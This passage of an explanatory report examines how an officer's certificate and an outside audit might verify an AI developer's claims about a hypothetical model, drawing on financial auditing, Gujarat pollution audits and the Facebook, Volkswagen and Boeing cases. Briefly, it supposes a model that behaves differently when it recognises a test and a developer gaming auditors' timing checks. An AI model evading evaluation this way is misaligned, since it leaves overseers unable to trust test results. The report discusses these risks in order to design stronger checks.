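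Attestation of controls seems to have cost companies near the exemption threshold a good deal, and its benefits to them are in doubt. It could be more useful at an AI developer. Exempt companies still have their accounts audited, so these studies all measure the effect of adding a second check. Tarnbrook's evaluation results have had no outside check, and an opinion on its logging system might be the first outside review of how it records its tests. The cost also matters much less, since an increase of $219,000 would be negligible for a frontier developer.

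The SEC is considering a much wider exemption from section 404(b), which requires an auditor's opinion on a company's internal controls. According to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* (2026), the May 2026 proposal would exempt 80.8 per cent of companies that file on domestic forms, although these account for only 6.5 per cent of the value of publicly held shares. The proposal would raise the threshold to $2 billion and exempt companies of any size until they had been filing reports for five years. If the SEC adopts it unchanged, Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, could go without an auditor's opinion on its controls until late 2031. Nobody has studied the effect of exempting a company that large. Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal* describes sharply divided public comments on the plan.

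### Inspecting the auditors

An attestation is useful only if the auditor did the work behind it. In the United States, the PCAOB inspects a selection of company audits every year and counts an audit as deficient if the firm signed its opinion without gathering enough evidence. It found deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. At the four largest American firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 per cent. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that audit quality improved again in 2025 across a broad range of firms. *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) reports better results at the six largest.

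In 2024, financial audit firms signed without enough evidence in about two of every five audits that inspectors examined, despite detailed standards and more than 20 years of inspections. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors choose many audits that look risky, and a deficient audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong. Auditors of AI developers have no comparable standards and no inspector. Their early work is unlikely to be better, and without inspections nobody would know how often it was deficient.

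Lower deficiency rates could mean that audits were better or that the PCAOB, under new leaders, had become more lenient. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) reports 39 enforcement actions against auditors by the PCAOB and the SEC in 2025, down from 58 the year before, and a 66 per cent fall in penalties. Canada's figures suggest that at least some of the improvement is real. CPAB (2026), the Canadian audit regulator, found significant problems in 23 per cent of the 120 audits it inspected in 2025, compared with 34 per cent in 2023.

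Even before 2025, auditors seldom paid large fines for deficient work. In *Audit Watchdog's Failure to Do Its Job Leaves Economy at Risk*, the American watchdog group POGO counted 808 defective audits by the four largest firms in PCAOB reports, but only 18 enforcement cases against those firms or their staff. The fines totaled $6.5 million, and POGO calculated that they could have been at least $1.6 billion.

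Inspections seem to change what auditors report, even without large fines. From 2010 the PCAOB looked more closely at whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls. Audit Analytics (2020) reports that the share of these opinions that found controls ineffective rose from 4.2 per cent for 2012 to 6.7 per cent for 2016, partly because of the PCAOB's work. Controls may have worsened in those years, but it seems more likely that auditors were looking harder. The costs that McCallen and colleagues measured also rose from 2011, after falling in 2009 and 2010, when auditors and companies had apparently become less attentive.

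Financial auditors also benefit because most transactions involve someone outside the company. An auditor can write to the bank to confirm a balance, or to the customer to confirm a sale. This works only if the auditor actually reaches the outside party. The Italian food company Parmalat collapsed in 2003 after Bank of America said that a letter Parmalat's auditors had relied on to confirm an account of €3.95 billion was forged.

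For Claim A, the cloud company that rented chips to Tarnbrook is an outsider of this kind, but Claim B has none. No bank or customer has its own record of Heron answering 48 of 200 questions correctly, so unless an outside evaluator ran the test, the only record of the score is Tarnbrook's. The auditor can compare one internal record with another, but somebody has to run the test again to get evidence that Tarnbrook did not create. In this respect, a safety evaluation is more like a measurement of smoke from a factory chimney than a set of accounts.

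### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories with a high potential for pollution to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Under the old system, each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment with 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half of the factories at random and changed four things for them:

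- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- A separate team of engineers went back to a random sample of the factories and repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

The engineers also took measurements at factories under the old system. Auditors there reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

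Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the factories where the new rules applied. They evidently knew how to measure smoke, so better training would not have solved the problem.

The factories also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation between factories, and the dirtiest factories accounted for most of the reduction. Truthful reports presumably had this effect because the regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity, and was most likely to do so in extreme cases. In 2015 Gujarat made random assignment part of its ordinary rules.

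This experiment is better evidence than any of the studies of company accounts, because the researchers assigned the factories at random and had an independent measure of the truth. Its main limitation is that all the changes were made together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. A developer that accepted a randomly assigned auditor but continued to pay that auditor itself might get much less of the benefit.

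Central payment would be easy to copy, since a public body could collect a fee from every developer and pay the auditors itself. Random assignment is harder because so few auditors are qualified. If only three teams could assess a biological weapons evaluation and two had conflicts of interest, only one team would be left to assign.

Re-checks would have to work differently too. If a regulator repeats one in five measurements, a pollution auditor who falsifies ten readings has about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one repeated. An auditor who signs one false opinion on an AI model would have only a 20 per cent chance of being re-checked. But there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could repeat part of every audit. It would have to choose the evaluations at random, without Tarnbrook or its auditor knowing the choice in advance.

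The second team would need the same weights, instructions and tools as the first, so the developer would have to keep a copy of everything it tested. A stored copy of Heron would stay the same, which would make its tests easier to repeat than readings of chimney smoke, which changes from day to day. The team would still have to allow for random variation in the answers. It would also reproduce the misleading score of a badly designed test, a problem Gujarat's engineers avoided because they knew what a correct measurement was.

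## When certified technical systems failed: Facebook, Volkswagen and Boeing

Heron is harder to define than company accounts or chimney smoke. It is more like a large engineered system, whose behaviour depends on software and on how people use it. People have long certified such systems, and three failures left detailed public records. An auditor approved Facebook's privacy controls after an app had taken data from tens of millions of users. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests but polluted heavily on the road. Boeing employees approved a flight-control system on behalf of the US regulator, and the system later contributed to two crashes. These cases are well known because certification failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

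### Facebook's favourable assessments

In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises. Facebook settled, and a 2012 order required it to run a privacy programme. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2011) explains that an independent professional would assess the programme within 180 days and then every other year for 20 years.

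Facebook hired the audit firm PwC for an attestation. Facebook's managers asserted that the programme was effective, and PwC (2018) examined that assertion against "Company-specific criteria". In its first report, PwC concluded that the privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" up to February 2013. It gave the same opinion for the two years to 11 February 2017. PwC wrote the reports for Facebook's managers and the FTC. The public first saw the 2017 report in 2018, when the privacy group EPIC (2018) obtained a redacted copy through a freedom of information request.

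By then the opinion looked very odd. In 2014 a researcher had used a personality quiz on Facebook to collect data about the people who took it and their friends. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. EPIC says 87 million people were affected. According to MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 audit said Facebook's data practices were A-OK*, Facebook found out in late 2015, near the middle of the period that PwC was assessing, and it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC. But the Guardian had reported the story that December, so PwC could have learned of it from the news and asked Facebook about it.

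The criteria were probably part of the problem. Facebook let developers collect data largely on their promise to follow its rules. An auditor could confirm that every developer had made the promise, and conclude that the control worked as Facebook described it, without learning whether any developer had kept the promise. The redactions make it hard to tell how far PwC went beyond this.

In March 2018 a former Cambridge Analytica employee, Christopher Wylie, told journalists how the company had used the data. The US government sued Facebook in 2019, alleging that it had failed to maintain a programme reasonably designed to address privacy risks, which was nearly the opposite of PwC's opinion. Facebook neither admitted nor denied the allegation, but agreed to pay $5 billion under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019).

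### The order that combined both signatures

The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) is the closest precedent for the arrangement Tarnbrook is considering, because it requires both an officer's certificate and an independent assessment of the same programme.

Every quarter, the chief executive and the designated compliance officers must certify that the company has maintained a privacy programme that complies with the order "in all material respects", and that the company is not aware of any material non-compliance that it has neither corrected nor disclosed to the FTC. The first statement is not limited to what the signers know. Once a year they also certify compliance with the whole order. The order names Mark Zuckerberg as a signer for as long as he is chief executive.

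Zuckerberg may rely only on his personal knowledge, on sub-certifications from knowledgeable staff, and on summaries of the company's privacy reviews and serious incidents. This limit also protects him, because if all his subordinates relied on the same faulty log, he would sign a false statement while still complying with the order. A clear advantage of the list is that it excludes the assessor's reports, so he can't rely on an auditor who had relied on him.

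The commissioners who approved the settlement said a false certificate would expose the signers to personal civil and criminal penalties (FTC (2019)). The order requires some of Facebook's other reports to be sworn under penalty of perjury, but not these certificates. A prosecutor would therefore probably use the general law on false statements to federal agencies, which covers only knowing and wilful falsehoods. The settlement also released Facebook's officers and directors from claims that they had violated the 2012 order before June 2019, so their new personal duty covered only future conduct.

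The order does much more to empower the assessor than to make the signers investigate. Facebook proposes the assessor, but the FTC, the Justice Department and a committee of independent directors can each reject the choice, and Facebook needs the committee's consent to remove the assessor. The assessor meets the committee every quarter without managers present. The assessor must give the FTC the working papers within ten days of a request and may not withhold any as confidential.

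None of the assessor's findings may "rely primarily on assertions or attestations" by Facebook's management. The assessor must sign a statement confirming this, list the evidence behind each finding and explain why it was sufficient. This is stricter than a rule that a representation letter is not sufficient evidence, because the assessor must also show readers what other evidence supported each finding.

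Facebook must also disclose every material fact to the assessor. If Facebook confirms that an outside developer has misused the data of 500 or more users, it must report this to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days. Under that rule, Facebook would have had to tell PwC about Cambridge Analytica.

### What the new assessor found

The first assessment under the new order covered the six months to April 2021. According to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*, the consulting firm Protiviti wrote a 230-page report that praised Facebook's investments but concluded that "substantial additional work is required". Facebook's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) emphasised the access the company had given the assessor and the progress it had made.

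Protiviti's report is evidence, but not proof, that the repairs worked. The firm, the criteria and the political climate had all changed since PwC's last report, and a six-month-old programme will have more gaps than a mature one. Still, Protiviti did find gaps, which the order had specifically required it to look for.

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had not fully complied with the 2020 order. Appel (2023) reports that the alleged violations came to light through the independent assessment. The FTC's staff thought that the gaps in compliance together presented "substantial risks to the public", but Wilson Sonsini's *Round Three FTC Proposes Further Restrictions on Meta's Privacy Practices* (2023) points out that heavy redactions hide what the gaps were. ZwillGen, a law firm, describes one of the more specific allegations, that coding errors in the Messenger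 Kids app let children join group chats and video calls with people their parents had not approved. Meta had told parents that they controlled their children's contacts, and the errors made that statement false without anyone having to lie.

The FTC proposed to bar Meta from releasing any new or changed product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data*, a legal commentary on the proposal, objects that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches". The objection has some force, because an assessor who could stop every launch would face great pressure to approve, and a programme of that size is unlikely to stay free of gaps for long.

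Three and a half years after the FTC made its allegations, nobody has ruled on whether they are true. Meta "vigorously" disputes them, as its lawyer told the commissioners at a hearing (FTC (2024)), but the two sides have mostly fought over who may change the order. The FTC decided in January 2025 that it could. In May 2025 an appeals court revived Meta's challenge, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* that Meta was still arguing on 12 November 2026 that only a federal court had jurisdiction. The FTC has not publicly accused Zuckerberg or a compliance officer of signing a false certificate.

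State governments have since obtained more money than the FTC did. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for false statements about privacy, including some made after the Cambridge Analytica scandal (Salvatore, *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*, 2026). Meta's August settlement with 29 states, in which it admitted no wrongdoing, included about $459 million for their Cambridge Analytica claims. Under that settlement, Meta and a committee of the states will jointly choose an auditor for its new child-safety measures, and the auditor will publish summaries (Hunton, *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children*, 2026). Tarnbrook could also improve its audits by giving another party a say in choosing the auditor, for example its insurers.

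### Volkswagen's emissions tests

A carmaker needs a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for each model it sells in the United States. According to EPA's *Volkswagen Clean Air Act Civil Settlement*, the carmaker has to show that representative test vehicles meet the emission limits. The certificate covers only cars that match the design in the application.

The official test took place on rollers in a laboratory and followed a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emission controls fully during a test and disabled some of them on the road.

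The laboratory results were therefore genuine. The cars that Volkswagen sold had the same software as the cars it tested, so an inspector comparing the two would have found no difference. But Volkswagen's applications did not disclose the software's purpose. The cars did not match the design that the EPA had approved, so strictly speaking the certificates did not cover them.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had paid them to measure diesel cars' emissions on American roads, and expected the cars to be clean. The researchers fitted portable instruments to three cars and published the results in May 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car,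 a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road too, so the instruments or the road testing itself were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' high readings.

These measurements showed that something was wrong, but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. Regulators questioned the company for more than a year, but it admitted the truth only in September 2015, after they had made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

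The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy* reports that the company admitted destroying documents about the scheme, so an auditor working from its files might not have uncovered it. Volkswagen's criminal penalty was $2.8 billion, for about 590,000 cars, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. In September 2015, the EPA told carmakers that it might also test cars under ordinary driving conditions, so they could no longer rely on knowing the test in advance.

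### Boeing's delegated approvals

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some of Boeing's own employees to approve designs on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to check everything itself. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that by 2016 the FAA had delegated 87 per cent of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing. This included the plans that contained the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without pilot input if a sensor indicated a possible stall (OPB (2025)).

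Boeing changed MCAS late in development. The original version worked only at high speed, in a manoeuvre that airline pilots rarely fly, and it moved the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and increased the movement to as much as 2.5 degrees, but the name stayed the same. The original had also needed a second kind of signal before it acted, whereas at low speed one faulty sensor could now trigger it repeatedly.

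Knowledge of the change failed to reach several of the people who had to approve the aircraft:

- The safety assessment that Boeing gave the FAA still described the weaker version.
- The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but important certification engineers at the same agency later told investigators that they did not.
- The FAA group that set pilot training believed that MCAS worked only at high speed. Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records Boeing's admission that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group about this.
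- The group's published report then lacked information about MCAS, according to American Machinist's *737 MAX Fraud Charge Settled with $2.5B Deal*, and Boeing did not tell airlines or their pilots about the system.

One of the two technical pilots learned of the change by chance in November 2016, when he saw MCAS operate at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to his colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. His earlier statements may have been honest, but he did not correct them. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

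*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process but that it still led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The office partly blamed FAA guidance that did not deal adequately with new technology in existing aircraft models (AVweb). An auditor who checked only whether the process had been carried out could have given Boeing a favourable opinion.

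The public learned of MCAS after a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. Another crashed in Ethiopia the following March, bringing the death toll to 346, and regulators then grounded the aircraft. Fortune's *Boeing pleads guilty to fraud in fatal 737 Max crashes* (2024) reports that Boeing made MCAS less powerful and had it use two sensors. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's new simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

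### Where each case failed

| | Facebook | Volkswagen | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signers vouched for | Privacy controls worked as managers described them | Test cars met emission limits | The design met safety rules |
| Main failure | The auditor's evidence and the company's own criteria | The test | The inquiry, because signers worked from an old description |
| Secondary failure | The auditor may not have known about the leak | The application left out the software | The regulator delegated most of the checking |
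| What revealed the truth | A whistleblower and journalists | University researchers with their own instruments | Two crashes |
| Time until the public knew | About four years from the data collection | About seven years from the first sales | About two and a half years from the change |
| Main repair | An assessor who cannot rely mainly on managers | Tests that carmakers cannot predict | A 2020 law requiring makers to tell the FAA about such systems and later changes to them |

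In all three cases, the problem was discovered outside the certification process. A second check of the same kind would probably not have helped, because another auditor reading Facebook's assertion, another laboratory running the official test or another Boeing engineer approving the old description would likely have reached the same conclusion.

### Lessons for Claims A and B

The FTC's rule against relying mainly on managers' statements is a useful test of the auditor's opinion on Claim A. The operation count would pass because the auditor checked it against other evidence. The statement that Heron used no weights from the abandoned attempt would pass if the recorded random seed supported it, but not if only the representation letter did.

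Volkswagen's method could also be used against Claim A. A dishonest developer could slow its software down while the auditor times a sample of Heron's text generation. This would make the declared 10 per cent utilisation look accurate and hide several weeks of other training. To guard against this, the auditor should compare the power used during the timed sample with the electricity supplier's readings from the original 59 days of text generation. If the chips drew far more power during those 59 days, they were probably doing more work than Tarnbrook declared.

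Boeing's failure is the one most likely to recur in Claim B. Developers change their models up to the last moment, and fingerprints of the weights would not reveal a new tool or a relaxed filter. The officer should therefore ask the teams that make the changes, because the testers may not know about them. Her certificate could add:

> The teams responsible for Heron's weights, instructions, filters and tools have each given me a dated list of changes. Schedule 1 shows every change made after an evaluation and who decided that it did not require a new test.

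Tarnbrook should have a similar duty to inform its auditor, since Facebook could know about a serious leak while PwC was assessing its controls. The FTC's 30-day limit is too long for a model that might reach millions of users in a week. The engagement letter could require Tarnbrook to report anything that might make either claim false within three days, even if it has not finished investigating.

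A fingerprint would not expose a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, just as it would not have exposed Volkswagen's software. The West Virginia researchers succeeded because they could put instruments on ordinary cars without Volkswagen's permission. Outsiders could test a model in a similar way by paying for ordinary accounts and mixing test requests with everyday ones, so that neither Heron nor Tarnbrook could easily tell them apart. They would be testing the model together with its filters, and a difference from the published results would not show what caused it. Tarnbrook could also close their accounts or forbid such research in its terms of service, so they would need a legal right to do it.

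## How much confidence two signatures add

If two signers tend to miss the same errors, as they probably would have at Facebook, the second signature adds much less than the first. The example below shows roughly how much less. Its inputs are only illustrative, because nobody has measured how many of AI developers' claims are false or how many of the false ones each signer would stop.

### An illustrative calculation

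Suppose developers draft 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false. For 100 of the false claims, someone at the company knows about the error, such as an engineer who saw a test run on the wrong weights. Nobody knows about the other 100 errors, which might come from a fault in the logging software.

The officer's inquiry stops 80 per cent of the known falsehoods and 5 per cent of the unknown ones. The auditor then stops the same shares of each kind that remain. The company never publishes a claim that either of them stops, and neither stops a true claim.

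| | True | False and known | False and unknown | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted | 800 | 100 | 100 | 20% |
| After the officer | 800 | 20 | 95 | 12.6% |
| After the auditor | 800 | 4 | 90.25 | 10.5% |

The last figure is 94.25 false claims out of 894.25. If each signer had stopped 80 per cent of all false claims, only 200 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 8 would have remained, or about 1 per cent of the 808 published claims.

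The officer stops 85 false claims. The auditor is just as good at finding them but stops about 21, because the officer has already removed most of the ones that either could easily find. About 96 per cent of the false claims that get past both are errors that nobody knew about.

Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change | Share false after both signatures |
|---|---|
| None | 10.5% |
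| Both signers stop every known falsehood | 10.1% |
| A third signer does the same work | 9.8% |
| Someone knows about 90% of the falsehoods | 3.1% |
| Someone knows about 10% of the falsehoods | 16.9% |
| Only 5% of the drafted claims are false | 2.4% |
| Each signer also stops 5% of true claims | 11.5% |
| Each signer stops only 30% of known falsehoods | 14.8% |
| The auditor stops 60% of unknown falsehoods | 5.0% |

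Perfect lie detection would barely reduce the share of false claims, but an auditor who could find most of the unnoticed errors would halve it. An auditor can find such an error only if some record contradicts the claim. The storage records might do this for Claim B, but for much of Claim C no record could.

The 80 per cent figure may be too high for deliberate lies. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat chooses the place where detection is least likely, so a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part. A company that wanted to hide a training run, for example, would use an undeclared cluster.

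Better inputs would have to come from tests. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) treats mock attacks on nuclear plants as a source of data on how well guards perform, although the guards know they are being tested. A regulator could similarly plant 40 errors in practice claims. Suppose the officer and the auditor each missed eight. If their mistakes were independent, there should be only one or two errors that both missed. If they missed the same eight, the second signature would have added nothing. But a regulator can only plant errors that someone has thought of, so such a test would provide little evidence about other errors.

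### Errors that pass both signers

In engineering, a common-mode error is a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an extreme example with ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if the failures are independent, but in 10 per cent of cases if they are perfectly correlated.

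Tarnbrook's faulty log is one such error, and a shared AI model can introduce another. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an input that fools one model also fools a judge model from the same provider. If Tarnbrook used a model to mark Heron's answers and the auditor re-marked them with a newer version of that model, the two sets of marks could agree but both be wrong.

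Measuring each signer separately would not show that both find the same errors hard to detect. In the calculation, either signer working alone would stop 42.5 per cent of the false claims. Someone who knew only that figure might multiply the two miss rates, 0.575 × 0.575, and expect 7.6 per cent of the published claims to be false. The true figure is 10.5 per cent because the signers tend to miss the same errors.

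### Circular reliance

Sometimes each signer relies on the other. Suppose that in March the auditor accepts the statement in Tarnbrook's representation letter that staff cannot delete test runs from the log. In June Tarnbrook updates Heron, and the officer certifies the log because the auditor found nothing wrong with it. When the auditor returns, the officer's new certificate seems to confirm the letter. Three documents now support the log, although nobody has tested it by trying to delete a run.

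If the auditor accepts whatever the officer says, 12.6 per cent of the published claims are false, the same share as with one signature, even though readers see two signatures.

Accounting rules discourage parts of this circle. SEC (2007) guidance makes managers responsible for keeping their own evidence for their assessment of internal controls. An SEC (2005) statement lets auditors give advice on controls as long as managers do not rely on the auditors to design or implement them. For the auditor, neither a representation letter nor a clean set of results is enough. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an American auditors' group, explains that an auditor cannot infer that a control works just because no misstatement turned up. Tarnbrook's auditor would therefore have to test the log itself, even if every result in the annex looked right.

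To find a circle, either signer can trace each statement back to the first person who saw something or the first machine that recorded it. Any trail that ends with the other signer's word needs new evidence, which can come from three places:

- **Outside the company.** A cloud provider's invoice does not depend on what Tarnbrook told anyone. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) makes the general point that two sources of evidence add more confidence if they rest on sufficiently different mechanisms.
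- **Doing the work again.** The auditor can have the fingerprints recalculated, re-run an evaluation or try to delete a run.
- **A regulator's random re-check.** If a regulator re-checked one published claim in five and found 60 per cent of the errors in those it checked, it would catch only about 11 of the 94 false claims. The larger benefit would come from auditors working harder because they might be next, as Gujarat's pollution auditors apparently did.

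Repeating the work is less useful if the second person already knows the expected answer. Hospitals have learned this from requiring two nurses to check certain medicines. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which nurses made over 90 per cent of the required checks, but only about 1 per cent were independent. In most of the others, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the answer, and these "primed" checks had no significant benefit. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, describes the second check there as "performative at best".

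Some hospital evidence supports double-checking. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors* found that errors were less likely to be harmful where staff had double-checked the medicine. The study looked back at past errors, so other differences between the cases could explain some of this result. Still, primed checks are easy to avoid here. Tarnbrook's auditor should calculate the operation count before reading the officer's figure, and decide what could be wrong with Claim B before opening her list of known doubts.

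### Reading the two results together

A reader will usually see a certificate and an audit report side by side, and they may not agree.

| Combination | What to conclude | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Clean certificate, clean opinion with reasonable assurance | The claim matches the records the auditor tested | Which records did both signers rely on? |
| Clean certificate, qualified opinion | The claim is fairly stated except for one error or gap | Did the officer know about it, and has she corrected her certificate? |
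| Clean certificate, clean opinion with limited assurance | The auditor noticed nothing wrong after fairly light work | Did the auditor test the log or only ask about it? |
| Certificate, disclaimer | The auditor's work gives no support to the claim | Was the evidence lost, never recorded or withheld? |
| Certificate, no audit | A named person answers for the claim | What did she examine, and did any auditor turn the work down? |

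A qualified opinion does not necessarily mean the officer lied. Suppose she signs on 1 March, and the auditor reports on 22 March that one evaluation used an old copy of Heron. She promised to publish a correction within seven days of learning about such an error. If she has published nothing by 29 March, she either disputes the finding or has broken her promise, and a reader should ask which. If the auditor qualified the opinion only because a record was missing, she may have nothing to correct. The other 13 results may still be usable, unless the system that failed also produced them.

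When an auditor disclaims an opinion, the most important question is why the evidence is missing. Losing a month's records to a disk failure is some reason for doubt, but refusing to hand over existing records is a much stronger one. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors work on a similar presumption. An insurer could do the same by pricing a policy as if the missing evidence were unfavourable.

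A certificate with many exceptions can look worse than a short, clean one. If an auditor is 95 per cent confident in each of Heron's 14 results, and errors in them are independent, the chance that all 14 are right is 0.95^14, or about 49 per cent. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes the same effect in safety cases, where adding any uncertain claim lowers the calculated confidence in the whole, so a more thorough case can score worse. A reader comparing two developers should therefore check that both are certifying the same claims before preferring the developer that sounds more certain.

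### When both signatures go out of date

A nurse in the study of children's wards said she skipped a full check of a familiar dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A dose may well stay the same for three shifts, but a developer can change a model several times in a week.

Suppose Tarnbrook relaxes one of Heron's filters in April. Claim A still describes the model that customers use, because the weights have not changed. Claim B remains true of the February tests but is no longer a good guide to the product. If Tarnbrook trains Heron further in May, both claims describe a model that customers no longer have. Brundage and colleagues list less obvious changes that can matter as much, including new sources for the model to search, a longer memory, and rules that send some users' questions to a different model.

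But if both signers learn in April that the log was already faulty in February, Claim B was false when they signed it, and they need to correct or withdraw their statements. Letting the statements lapse would hide the mistake. PCAOB's *Auditing Standards* make the same distinction, with one standard for subsequent events and another for facts that existed at the date of the report but emerged later.

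Brundage and colleagues propose that each certification list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that it lapse or drop to a lower level when one of them changes materially. They admit that nobody has agreed on how large a change should count. If every change counted, Heron's certificate might last a week, and Tarnbrook would soon treat renewals as a formality. Tarnbrook could set the rule in advance:

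> This certificate and the auditor's report apply to the weights, instructions, filters and tools listed in the annex. After any change to these, Tarnbrook will repeat the three evaluations whose results were closest to a threshold and publish the new results within seven days. Both documents lapse on 1 September 2027, or earlier if a result crosses its threshold or if Tarnbrook trains the model further or gives it a new tool.

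The officer and the auditor should renew their statements at the same time. PCAOB's *AS 2805 ARM Amendment* directs a former auditor to get an updated representation letter from the company's management before reissuing an old report for use beside newer accounts. Without a similar rule, Tarnbrook could print its March audit report next to a certificate signed in August, and readers might assume the auditor had seen the August model.

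### False comfort

Two signatures may do harm if readers trust them too much. Suppose an insurer agrees to pay $10 million if a signed claim proves false. If 10.5 per cent of such claims are false, the insurer must charge at least $1.05 million to break even. If it assumed that two signers are almost never wrong and put the figure at 1 per cent, it would charge only $100,000. With no signatures, it might have assumed the worst and refused to insure the claim, which would have been safer than charging too little.

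The signers may also trust each other too much. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan argued that adding guards to a nuclear plant could make it less secure, partly because guards may leave the work to one another. In his example, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, and a force of six is useless. Bunn replied that the result depends heavily on that assumption. If each extra guard makes the others only 5 per cent less effective, a larger force soon becomes almost perfect. Neither calculation is based on data about real guards.

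The same uncertainty applies to officers and auditors. If relying on each other cut each signer's success at catching known falsehoods from 80 to 50 per cent, about 115 false claims would get past both of them, the same number as would get past one diligent officer working alone. Zhao and colleagues report that responsibility can become diffuse between two nurses in this way, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior one. One precaution is to have the signers vouch for different things, the officer for having disclosed everything relevant and the auditor for having tested the evidence independently.

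Defenders of paired signatures can reply that the signatures are useful even when they verify little. A named person has to answer for the claim, which may make that person more careful. Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditing research which found that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improved results. The signatures also preserve evidence. If Claim B proves false in 2028, an investigator could read whom the officer questioned, what the auditor tested and which weights the machines loaded. Tarnbrook might have deleted those records long before if it had not needed them to support a certificate. Once investigators have found a fault in one company's log, officers and auditors checking other companies' logs can look for the same fault.

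This is a good reason to keep the signatures, but it doesn't help the first people harmed by an unknown error or correct an insurer who believes the 1 per cent figure. A regulator could correct that belief by re-checking a random sample of signed claims and publishing how many were false. If 10 out of 100 sampled claims were false, the true share would probably be between 5 and 18 per cent, or higher if the regulator's tests had missed the same errors as the signers.
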